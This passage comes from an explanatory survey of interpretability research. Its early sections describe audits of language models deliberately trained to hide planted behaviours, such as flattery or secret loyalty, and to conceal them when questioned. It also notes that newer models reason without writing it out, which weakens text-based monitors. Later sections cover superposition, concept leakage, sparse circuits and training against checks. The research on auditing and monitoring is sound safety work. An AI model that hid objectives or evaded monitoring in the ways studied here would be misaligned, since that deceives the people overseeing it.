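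The three successful teams had interpretability tools, but they could also read the training data, which the fourth team could not. Šekrst and Geld report that auditors with sparse autoencoders failed to find the cause without that data. So the audit shows that more access helps, but not how much of the help came from looking at activations.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested the tools separately in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. They combined two ways of planting each behaviour with two ways of training the model not to disclose it, which produced 56 models. The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could always chat with its target and usually had one extra tool. It succeeded if one of its ten final guesses was right.

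| Extra tool | Behaviour found |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes many texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model sets up many conversations in which the target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A helper model writes many openings for the target's own answers | 51.6% |
| The auditor pushes the target's activations in an "honest" direction | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the target's inputs and outputs. Tools that read or changed activations helped on some models. Averaged over five such tools, the success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the weaker training against confession. The rate hardly changed on models that had learned from examples of the behaviour. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model.

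This may be partly because of how the auditor received the information. It saw the sparse autoencoder's features from one layer on 50 generic prompts, which might never trigger a behaviour that appears only in special circumstances. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the auditor sometimes ignored or misread relevant evidence from a tool, so a better auditor might get more from the same features. Still, *AuditBench* is the fairest of these comparisons, because it tested every tool on the same models with the same scoring.

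Activation oracles are language models that answer questions about another model's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, similarly concludes that they have not clearly helped auditing agents, although they were among the better internal tools in *AuditBench*. In all these tests, researchers plant the behaviour with narrow extra training. As *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out, nobody knows whether a tool that finds planted behaviour would also find behaviour that arose naturally.

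Interpretability tools give stronger evidence when they find a fault than when they find none. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who is optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little".

### Descriptions in plain English

With a newer tool, an auditing agent did better than the alternatives on a deliberately misaligned model, and could find the hidden objective even without seeing the training data that had caused it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two modified copies of a language model together. One copy turns the activations h into a short English description, and the other turns the description back into activations ĥ. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖², so a description is judged by how accurately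 the activations can be reconstructed from it.

Šekrst and Geld argue that a description can be false even when the second copy accurately reconstructs the activations from it. They imagine the description "this state responds to words like 'sorry', and it is the model deciding to soften bad news." The second copy may need only the part about "sorry" to rebuild the activations, so the part about softening bad news could be false without affecting the score.

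The developers' measurements support this. They removed single claims from descriptions and found that true claims about the text helped reconstruction more than false ones, but false claims on a related subject helped more than unrelated ones. The score therefore rewards being close to the right subject. The rate of invented details did not fall during training. These measurements covered only claims about the text that the model was reading, which are easier to check than claims about what the model is doing with it.

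Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend treating the descriptions as hypotheses and testing them in other ways, and in some cases their own tests were convincing. When a model was writing a rhyme, the description mentioned a plan to end the line with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. In another case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes switched languages, and the descriptions suggested that it was treating an English-speaking user as Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which the prompts had been translated but the answers had not. Because nobody had planted that fault, finding it is better evidence of practical use than success in an audit game.

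Šekrst and Geld reply that such checks are missing where developers most need them. If a model is described as suspecting that it is being tested, experiments can confirm that some internal state differs between tests and real use, but that state might only reflect how artificial the prompt looks. This is a fair objection to reading the descriptions as reports of a model's beliefs. It matters less for a developer who only wants to know how the model will behave. That developer can use a test that Šekrst and Geld themselves propose, which is to edit a description, steer the model with the difference between the two versions, and see whether its behaviour changes as predicted.

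The large laboratories have meanwhile become less ambitious about explaining models completely. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems. Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team now concentrates on work that could help with safety within about 18 months, because fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult and translating activations into text looks more tractable.

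Lindsey also says that looking inside models is becoming more urgent, because monitors that read only a model's text may miss more. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Anthropic already uses activation-based monitors in deployed systems, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

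## What training for several objectives does inside the network

The objectives a network is trained for may affect how easy it is to interpret. Most of the evidence concerns robustness. One theory is that superposition causes both adversarial examples and unreadable neurons, so robust networks should be easier to interpret.

### A toy model of superposition

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied superposition in a network small enough to check by hand. Its input x is a list of n features, each of which is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m hidden numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

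h = Wx

x′ = max(0, Wᵀh + b).

Column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction that represents feature i. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on the more important features.

In the simplest case, the network has two features and one hidden number, with W = (1, −1) and b = 0, so the hidden number is x₁ − x₂. An input of (0.8, 0) gives 0.8 and an input of (0, 0.8) gives −0.8, and the network rebuilds both inputs exactly. It fails only when both features are active. For example, it turns (0.8, 0.5) into (0.3, 0).

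If each feature is active 5% of the time, independently of the other, both are active on 0.25% of inputs, and a network that stores both in the hidden number has an average squared error of about 0.0008. A network that stores only the first feature, and always outputs the average value of the second, has an error of about 0.016. Sharing the hidden number is therefore much better when features are rare, but storing one feature is better once each is active more than about 57% of the time.

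Elhage and colleagues measure how much feature i overlaps with the others by

sum over j ≠ i of (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²,

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1. The result is zero if feature i is perpendicular to all the others. At 1 or more, some group of other features can activate its direction as strongly as feature i itself can. The overlap is 1 for both features in the example. A simpler summary is the number of features per dimension, which is the sum of the squared entries of W divided by m. This works because a feature that the network has learned has a length close to 1. The example has two features per dimension.

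Overlap could also help an attacker. Without superposition, the output for feature 1 has input weights (1, 0, 0, …), but with superposition the weights are more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …). Suppose 100 other features each overlap with feature 1 by 0.1 or −0.1. An attacker who shifts each of them by 0.05 in the harmful direction moves the output by up to 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5 without changing feature 1. On normal inputs few features are active at once, so these errors rarely add up.

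In the toy model, networks became more than three times as vulnerable to attack as superposition formed, and their vulnerability closely tracked the number of features per dimension. If real networks work the same way, adversarial training should reduce superposition. That would make neurons easier to interpret, but the network would represent fewer features and so lose accuracy. In a brief test, Elhage and colleagues found that adversarial training did reduce superposition, though removing it completely required attacks 80% as large as the input. They were reluctant to guess how much of real networks' vulnerability superposition explains.

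### Do attacks exploit the overlap?

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the idea on small classifiers. The input contains evidence for k classes, and the network must squeeze it through m hidden numbers before picking the class with the most evidence. If w_c is the direction that represents class c, the most efficient attack from class j to class k changes the inputs for every class c in proportion to

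w_c · (w_k − w_j).

The attacks found by projected gradient descent closely matched this prediction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, compared with about zero for random directions. The table shows that robust accuracy fell as the researchers packed more classes into the same number of dimensions.

| Network | 1 class per hidden number | 2 classes | 3 classes | 4 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
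| Two hidden numbers | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five hidden numbers | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Robust accuracy was 87.2% with ten classes in five hidden numbers but 11.1% with eight classes in two, so the fall isn't simply due to having more classes.

The evidence from real images is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the output, and tested whether the overlap between classes in that layer predicted how an attack would affect the classes it wasn't aimed at. When the layer held two numbers, the correlation was 0.89, but the network was only 58.7% accurate on normal images. With ten numbers, accuracy rose to 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16. Overlap in the last layer explains little about attacks when the layer has room for all ten classes. The researchers conclude that superposition is sufficient for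 adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

They also found that weight decay, a common penalty on large weights added to the training loss, can increase overlap. As they strengthened the penalty in networks without a narrow layer, the number of dimensions that accounted for most of the variation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the reverse effect, that of robustness on superposition. They trained toy networks with 100 features and 20 hidden dimensions, some on normal inputs and some on an equal mix of normal and attacked inputs. Adversarial training lowered the number of features per dimension. In one pair of networks they examined closely, features overlapped about twice as much on average in the ordinary network as in the robust one. Robust networks also resisted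 attacks better than their number of features per dimension would predict, so the arrangement of the features probably matters too.

Nobody knows the true features of a real image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis measured superposition indirectly. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of ImageNet classifiers and found that, with the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed robust networks' activations more accurately. They take this as a sign of less superposition and say they can't think of another explanation. But a robust network may discard fine detail, so its activations vary in fewer directions. An autoencoder would then reconstruct them more accurately even if the remaining features overlapped just as much. Gorton and Lewis also call the classifiers ResNet-18s but list the layer widths of the larger ResNet-50, so part of the description must be wrong.

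In the same networks, attacked images activated more autoencoder features than normal ones, 351 against 126 in the last stage. The theory predicts this, but it could also happen because attacked images produce unfamiliar activations, which an autoencoder may need more features to describe.

### Which features does robust training remove?

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes that adversarial training reduces superposition by discarding features that an attacker can easily change. To test this, Elimadi used the same kind of toy network and multiplied 30 of the 100 features by 6.0 to make them strong and the other 70 by 0.2 to make them weak. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity tested, while the ordinary network dropped none at the two highest levels.

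This result is partly due to the chosen numbers. A weak feature is never larger than 0.2, but the attack is 10% as large as the average input, or about 0.9 or more. An attacker can therefore erase or fake any weak feature, while an active strong feature is always larger than 4.6. Features of more similar strength would make a harder test. Elimadi also ran the experiment with 100 equally strong features, and adversarial training again made the network drop more of them. But Elimadi chose the four levels of sparsity because the effect appears consistently at those levels.

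The comparison with the ordinary network is also less clear than it looks, because Elimadi counts a feature as represented if its direction has a length of at least 0.01, even though a fully learned feature has a length near 1. The ordinary network may therefore represent some of the 70 weak features only faintly.

The paper adds that the dropped features overlapped more than the others, but its printed formula can't show this. The formula uses WWᵀ, a 20-by-20 matrix that compares hidden units with each other, while comparing the 100 features requires WᵀW. The code may have used the right matrix, but this part of the explanation is unsupported until someone checks.

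The central idea still fits other evidence. Tsipras and colleagues, whose constructed problem had one strong feature and thousands of weak ones, also trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens. The ordinary classifier gave some weight even to pixels only weakly related to the answer, while the robust one gave them none. If robust networks are easier to read because they ignore weak features, reading one would not explain an ordinary network that still uses them.

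### Fewer features, or more?

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training can change the number of features in either direction. To count them, they train a sparse autoencoder on a layer's activations and compute each feature's share pᵢ of the total activation over many inputs. The effective number of features is

F = exp(−sum of pᵢ log pᵢ).

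The sum, with its minus sign, is the entropy of the shares. If four features have equal shares, F is 4. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, F is about 2.6, because the layer mostly uses one feature. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the measure of superposition. A value above 1 means the layer represents more effective features than it has neurons.

The count depends on the autoencoder. In a test on a small network with a very weak sparsity penalty, F kept growing as the researchers enlarged the autoencoder, because the autoencoder split single features into several. With a stronger penalty F levelled off, and with a very strong one the features disappeared. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) cites Paulo and Belrose, who found that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learned different features.

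Bereska and colleagues therefore rely only on comparisons between networks measured with the same settings. Even these comparisons can mislead if adversarial training changes the size of the activations. Doubling the activations quadruples the squared reconstruction error but only doubles the sparsity penalty, so the same penalty setting encourages sparsity less. To reduce such effects, Gorton and Lewis rescaled the activations before training their autoencoders.

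The table shows the largest changes that Bereska and colleagues report after adversarial training. The first two rows are for small networks trained on pictures of digits or clothing, and the others are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Change in effective features |
|---|---|
| Small networks, two classes | Up to twice as many |
| Small networks, ten classes | Up to 60% fewer |
| ResNet-18, early layers | Up to 50% fewer |
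| ResNet-18, late layers | Up to four times as many |

They attribute the pattern to a network's spare capacity. Training can add features that help resist attacks when the task is easy and there are plenty of neurons, but it has to drop some features when the task is hard or there are few neurons. Single-layer networks with 8 hidden units lost features on every task, while those with 512 gained features even with ten classes. The increase in the late layers disappeared in a ResNet-18 a quarter of the normal width. The explanation doesn't fit every result, since some networks with two classes had fewer features than similar ones with three, and moderate attacks sometimes increased the count where stronger ones reduced it.

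Spare capacity may also reconcile these results with the other studies. The toy networks of Gorton and Lewis and Elimadi had five times as many features as hidden numbers, so they had no room for more features. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and CIFAR-10 has ten, so an ImageNet classifier probably has less spare capacity than a CIFAR-10 classifier of the same design. But the two groups measured different things in their image classifiers, so someone would have to apply both measures to the same networks to find out whether the results agree.

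Having fewer effective features doesn't necessarily make a network easier to read. Dropout, a common training method that randomly switches off neurons, reduced the effective number of features by up to 50% in experiments by Bereska and colleagues. They suggest that the network copies each feature across several neurons so that it isn't lost when some are switched off, which leaves room for fewer features. Someone reading the network one neuron at a time might then find it harder to understand. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* uses adversarial training to separate two other possible meanings of "simple", which are having simple representations and having small circuits (sets of connected parts that each carry out a particular computation).

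Researchers have to test people to learn whether they can interpret a network. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) finds that people can't necessarily interpret a unit that matches a labelled concept. It also cites a comparison of nine vision networks in which the more capable networks were not necessarily easier to interpret.

### Gradients that look meaningful

An older reason to think that robust networks are easier to understand comes from pictures of their gradients. Tsipras and colleagues computed how much a small change to each pixel would change the loss, and displayed the results as an image. These images looked like noise for ordinary networks but followed the edges of the objects for adversarially trained ones.

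They also made large changes to photographs by repeatedly following the gradient. With a robust network, the result often looked like a member of another class, whereas with an ordinary network it looked like the original photograph with noise added. They judged all these images by eye and called the gradient experiments "only exploratory".

A linear classifier shows why adversarial training could have this effect. If the score is w · x, an attacker who can change every pixel by ε can lower the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Suppose a pixel differs from its average by only 0.01, in the direction of the correct class. A weight of 0.5 on that pixel adds 0.005 to the correct score, but if ε is 0.03, it also lets an attacker subtract 0.015, so adversarial training removes such weights. Because the gradient of the score is w, removing them clears the speckle from the gradient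 map and leaves only the strongly predictive pixels.

In this example, the two maps are equally faithful. The ordinary classifier's speckled map shows exactly how the score depends on each pixel. It looks meaningless because the classifier adds up thousands of weak clues. The robust classifier's map looks better because the classifier itself has changed.

A map can also look meaningful but explain a decision poorly, because a gradient measures only the effect of very small changes. The network from the previous section labels an image "horse" if it contains either a horse or a watermark. If an image contains both, a small change to the watermark hardly affects the answer, so the gradient there may be close to zero. An auditor who saw a clean outline of the horse would then be wrongly reassured that the network doesn't rely on the watermark.

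Adversarial training, like certification, covers only small changes, so it is unlikely to remove a shortcut like this. To check a map, an auditor could remove the highlighted regions and measure the effect, as Rabbi and colleagues did, and then do the same with the dark regions. Asking people how sensible the map looks can't replace this test.

### When objectives share features

A developer who trains for several objectives might hope to find a separate part of the network for each one, and to check or repair the parts individually. Overlapping features make this difficult. The appendix by Stevinson and colleagues contains an example with three classes and two hidden numbers, which can equally well stand for three properties that a network reads from its activations:

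| Property | Direction in network A | Direction in network B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, −0.71) |

Suppose a developer adds (−1, 1) to the activations to weaken property 1 and strengthen property 2. In network A, property 3 doesn't change, because −0.71 + 0.71 = 0. In network B, it falls by 1.41. Both networks have three features in two dimensions, so the developer can't tell in which network the edit is safe by counting features. The developer needs to know the features' directions, including those of properties the edit isn't meant to change.

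The same arithmetic applies to an edit that removes a single property. Suppose a hiring model represents race and technical experience along unit vectors whose inner product is 0.3. Moving a résumé's activations by 2 along the race direction also changes their component along the experience direction by 0.6. The candidate might then lose an interview because of an edit meant to make the decision fair.

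Better tools could help with overlap. If a sparse autoencoder finds the right directions, the developer can see that race and experience are different features and choose an edit that changes only one. But two objectives can also depend on the same feature, and no tool can assign that feature to just one of them. For example, a language model needs to recognise that a question is about poisons both to help a worried parent and to refuse a poisoner. Removing that feature might reduce harmful answers but make the answers to parents worse. Some training methods may even encourage this sharing, as Celik and colleagues argue for MOSEL.

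The evidence that overlapping directions cause side effects between real objectives is still indirect. Where a network reads its properties along fixed directions, a change along one direction must shift the reading along any direction that overlaps it, but later layers can weaken or worsen the side effect. Stevinson and colleagues tested this on classes under attack, not on repairs to fairness or safety. In one experiment, they forced one class's direction to stay perpendicular to all the others, and attacks between the other classes then did not change that class's inputs. This supports the idea that the side effects come from overlap, at least in a toy network.

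Evidence from language models is harder to interpret. The neurons that mattered for both helpfulness and harmlessness in Tanwar and Atanasova's reward models don't necessarily contain shared features. Karvonen and Marks's edit against race and gender bias noticeably reduced one model's general knowledge and hardly affected another's. Overlap between the directions they edited and those the model uses for general knowledge might explain the larger loss, but they didn't measure the angles between them.

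## Making interpretability one of the objectives

The networks in the previous section became easier or harder to interpret as a side effect of training for something else. A developer can also train for interpretability directly. As with fairness, this requires a formula that training can minimise, but a low value of the formula doesn't prove that anyone can understand the network.

### Penalising forbidden inputs

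Sometimes a developer already knows that part of an input shouldn't matter, such as the watermark on the horse photographs. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, mark these parts in the training examples and minimise

L(f(x), y) + λ × sum over the marked inputs x_d of (∂S/∂x_d)²,

plus a small penalty on large weights. S is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the network gives to each class. With two classes, the derivative of S is (1 − 2p) times the derivative of the network's raw score, where p is the probability of the first class. The penalty is therefore strongest when the network is confident.

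One test used handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. In the training images, the shade of the square was 255 minus 25 times the digit, so every 3 had a shade of 180 and every 7 a shade of 80. In the test images, the shade was random. An ordinary network was 99.6% accurate on the training images and 55% accurate on the test images. With a penalty for relying on the squares, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same as for a network trained and tested on digits without squares.

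The developer can't choose λ in the usual way, by accuracy on held-out data, because that data usually contains the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the two main terms are about equal in size. If λ is far too large, the network does no better than guessing. The developer may need to mark only a few examples. In a toy problem, 50 marked images (0.2% of the data) were enough if every training batch included some of them.

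If nobody knows what the shortcut is, the developer can train a second network with a penalty on the inputs that mattered most to the first, then a third. An expert can then judge which network uses sensible evidence. On the digits, the second network matched the accuracy of a network trained without squares. But the last network in the series went back to using the squares in some cases, so the method depends on the expert's judgement.

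### Predicting through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The first part, g, turns the input into scores for concepts that people have named, such as "bone spurs" in an x-ray. The second part, f, sees only these scores and predicts the answer. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared three ways to train one. Joint training minimises

L(f(g(x)), y) + λ × sum over the concepts j of L(gⱼ(x), cⱼ),

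where cⱼ is the correct label for concept j. In sequential training, g first learns the concepts and f then learns from g's scores. In independent training, f learns from the correct concept labels instead.

Concept Bottleneck Models (Koh et al., 2020) describes models trained to grade arthritis in knee x-rays from ten concepts, and to identify 200 bird species from 112 concepts such as wing colour.

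| Training | Error in arthritis grade (root mean square, on a scale of 0 to 3) | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |

Using the concepts didn't reduce accuracy on x-rays, but reduced it by between 2.4 and 6.8 points on birds. The concepts also let a person correct the model. When the researchers replaced two of an x-ray's concept scores with the correct values, the error fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3. But correcting concepts slightly increased the error of a jointly trained model with a small λ. Koh and colleagues conclude that accuracy on the task and on the concepts isn't enough to predict whether corrections will help.

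### Concept leakage

A concept layer can predict every label correctly and still pass on information that the labels don't contain, which researchers call leakage. For example, a hypothetical loan network scores applicants on two concepts, "stable income" and "low debt", and a score above 0.5 means yes. The network approves applicants whose two scores add up to more than 1.7, so two applicants with a yes on both concepts can get different decisions.

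| Applicant | Stable income | Low debt | Sum | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | Approve |
| Woman | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.6 | Refuse |

Both applicants have a stable income and low debt, so the concept layer is right about both. But the exact value of the second score also depends on the applicant's sex, and the network uses that value to decide. A bank employee who reads the concepts sees "yes" twice for each applicant and can't tell why the bank refused the woman. If the employee sets her scores to 1, the network approves her, although the concepts were already correct.

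The concept loss does little to prevent this. Cross-entropy is 0.11 for a score of 0.9 and 0.36 for a score of 0.7. With λ = 0.01, the value Koh and colleagues used for birds, the difference adds only 0.0025 to the total loss.

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) reports leakage even when the concept layer had never been trained on the final task, which was telling odd digits from even ones. The two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", but the images contained no 4s or 5s, so the correct labels were always "no" and were useless for the task. Yet a second network that saw only the two concept scores was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An image's score for "is a 4" depends on how much it resembles a 4, which differs from digit to digit.

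Missing concepts make leakage worse. In another test, the task was to detect whether at least two of three numbers were positive, but the model had concepts for only two of the numbers. A model using only perfect labels for those two would rank a random "yes" case above a random "no" case 87.5% of the time, counting ties as half. The jointly trained model reached 99.9%, so information about the third number must have leaked through.

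*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as

H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

where H is uncertainty in bits, c the yes-or-no concepts and ĉ the scores. Suppose that, among applicants with two yeses, half are men whom the bank's records show as approved and half are women whom they show as refused. The concepts alone leave one bit of uncertainty about the decision and the scores remove it, so the leakage is one bit.

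The simplest fix is to round the scores to 0 or 1. In the loan example, both applicants would then have the same scores and get the same decision. But ten yes-or-no concepts allow 1,024 combinations, and Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless ones can together capture a lot about an image.

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead penalises the information that the concept layer keeps about the input, while preserving the information needed to predict the answer. It reports less leakage and higher accuracy across six kinds of model. This might not fix the loan network, because sex helps to predict the recorded decisions, so the penalty could leave information about sex in the concept layer. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) splits the prediction into a tree of smaller decisions, each with its own concepts, so that fewer scores can carry extra information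 at each step.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that removing all leakage is the wrong aim, because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete and a model without leakage will be inaccurate. With only 22 bird concepts, such a model was 47.6% accurate, while one with 500 extra unlabelled activations reached 73.3%. To keep corrections useful, training also penalised the model's errors when every concept score was replaced with its correct value. This is a good case for leakage in bird identification, but it doesn't help a bank that has to show that sex plays no part in its decisions, because the unlabelled activations could contain information about sex.

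People also rarely correct every concept. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, trained bird models with Espinosa Zarlenga's loss and corrected 50 concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders. Correcting all 50 lowered the average error loss slightly. But in 91.2% of the orders, the loss at some point along the way was higher than before any correction. They then added a second penalty,

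max(0, loss after one more correction − loss before it),

which reduced the share to 51.4% and changed accuracy by only about 0.1 points. The remaining harm was small: the largest increase in loss along the way averaged 0.0004, down from 0.0054.

### Keeping most weights at zero

Another way to make a network readable is to give it very few connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models on Python code to

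minimise L(f(x), y) subject to ‖W‖₀ ≤ K,

where ‖W‖₀ is the number of nonzero weights. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, lowering the number kept over the first half of training. Their sparsest models kept about one weight in 1,000, far fewer than developers usually keep when they prune for speed.

To measure interpretability, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still perform it when everything else in the model was fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. Removing only the circuit for a task severely damaged the model's performance on that task.

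The circuit for quotation marks had only nine connections. One neuron detected an opening quotation mark, another recorded whether it was single or double, and a later component copied that information to the end of the string. A second circuit counted nested brackets by averaging a signal over the preceding text. The researchers correctly predicted from this that long lists would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistakes, which suggests that the researchers had learned something about those models too.

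Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. For a model of fixed size, keeping fewer weights made circuits smaller but raised the loss. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights did better on both, so increasing the size avoids part of the trade-off. The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and explained only those by hand, which took about a day each. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be understood one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

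In January 2026, another team found small circuits in an ordinary model without any special training. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between verb forms such as "is" and "are". Earlier work had looked at each layer's outputs, which mix many neurons together. Arora and colleagues looked at the neurons before this mixing, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and used a better estimate of each neuron's influence. They scored a circuit by its faithfulness,

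(circuit alone − nothing) / (whole model − nothing),

where each term is the model's preference for the correct verb and "nothing" means that every neuron is at its average value. If the whole model prefers the correct verb by 4 points, the circuit alone by 3.8 and nothing by 0, faithfulness is 95%. About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness, as small a circuit as sparse autoencoder features gave.

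This weakens the case for using 100 times more compute just to get small circuits. But the two studies aren't directly comparable because Gao and colleagues counted connections and Arora and colleagues counted neurons. A short list of neurons may still be hard to understand if each one connects to thousands of others. The main parts of Gao and colleagues' quotation-mark circuit had only 41 connections to the rest of the network.

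### Explanations that are fair to every group

A model that treats groups equally in its decisions may still give them different or worse explanations. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, propose that two people who are alike in every relevant respect should get the same explanation, whatever their group:

P(E | relevant inputs, group a) = P(E | relevant inputs, group b),

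where E is the explanation. Their example is two loan applicants who differ only in their group. The bank approves both, but the model penalises one more for debt and rewards the other more for income.

Suppose the first applicant gets +3 for income and −1 for debt, and the second gets +2 and −1.5. Both totals are above zero, so the bank approves both. If both debts and their penalties double, the totals become 1 and −1, and the bank refuses only the second applicant. Comparing the explanations would have revealed the problem before any decision differed.

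Explanations can be equal across groups and still be wrong, so their accuracy needs checking too. Popoola and Sheppard cite research in which explanations were less accurate for minorities. They also want all groups to be equally able to understand explanations and act on them, which no existing metric measures. Some researchers already add differences between groups' explanations to the training loss.

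The definition requires someone to decide which inputs are relevant. If occupation counts as relevant, a model may treat jobs held mostly by women more harshly and still satisfy the definition. Popoola and Sheppard also argue that tools that use only a finished model's outputs can never certify this kind of fairness without assumptions about cause and effect, though such tools can still find violations, as the tests with matched résumés did.

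### When the check is part of the training

Every method in this section trains networks to optimise something that could otherwise have been used to check them. There is a simple argument that this makes the check weaker evidence that a network meets its objective. Suppose 95% of networks that meet the objective pass the check, and 10% of those that don't. If half of all networks meet the objective, a network that passes has a 90% chance of meeting it. Now suppose that training on the check raises the pass rate of networks that don't meet the objective to 90%. A network that passes then has only a 51% chance of meeting the objective, compared with 50% before the check.

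Training on the check may also produce more good networks, which is the reason for doing it. If it raised their share from 50% to 80%, a network that passed would have an 81% chance of being good. But passing would add only one percentage point to that chance. The rest depends on the training having worked, which the developer needs a different check to confirm.

The bird models support the argument. Training on fully corrected concepts gave good results when every concept was corrected at test time, but correcting only some of them, in most orders, still made results worse at some point. Elazar and Goldberg's text classifiers likewise held the adversary used in training to about 50% accuracy, but a newly trained probe did better. Popoola and Sheppard cite research in which unfair models passed audits based on the models' explanations.

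A developer can train on one interpretability tool and keep another for testing. Ross and colleagues did this when they trained their network with a penalty and tested it on randomly shaded squares. The circuit sizes in the sparse language models are also fairly independent evidence, because training limited the number of weights but not the size of any circuit.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a separate test for leakage. It shuffles the concept labels among the training images, so they no longer describe the images, and retrains the model. A model that still classifies well must be using something other than the concepts' meanings. On a task with 100 classes, where guessing is right 1% of the time, one older design reached 5% accuracy, and another design was almost as accurate as with the correct labels. Because the test retrains the model, it shows whether a design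 tends to leak but can't measure how much a particular trained network leaks.

A held-out tool is only useful if it can fail for different reasons from the one used in training. Two probes of the same design on the same layer might miss the same information. The tool also loses its independence if the developer keeps training new networks until one passes. If each bad network has a 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 88%. The chosen network therefore needs a fresh check, just as the best of MOSEL's 25 settings did.
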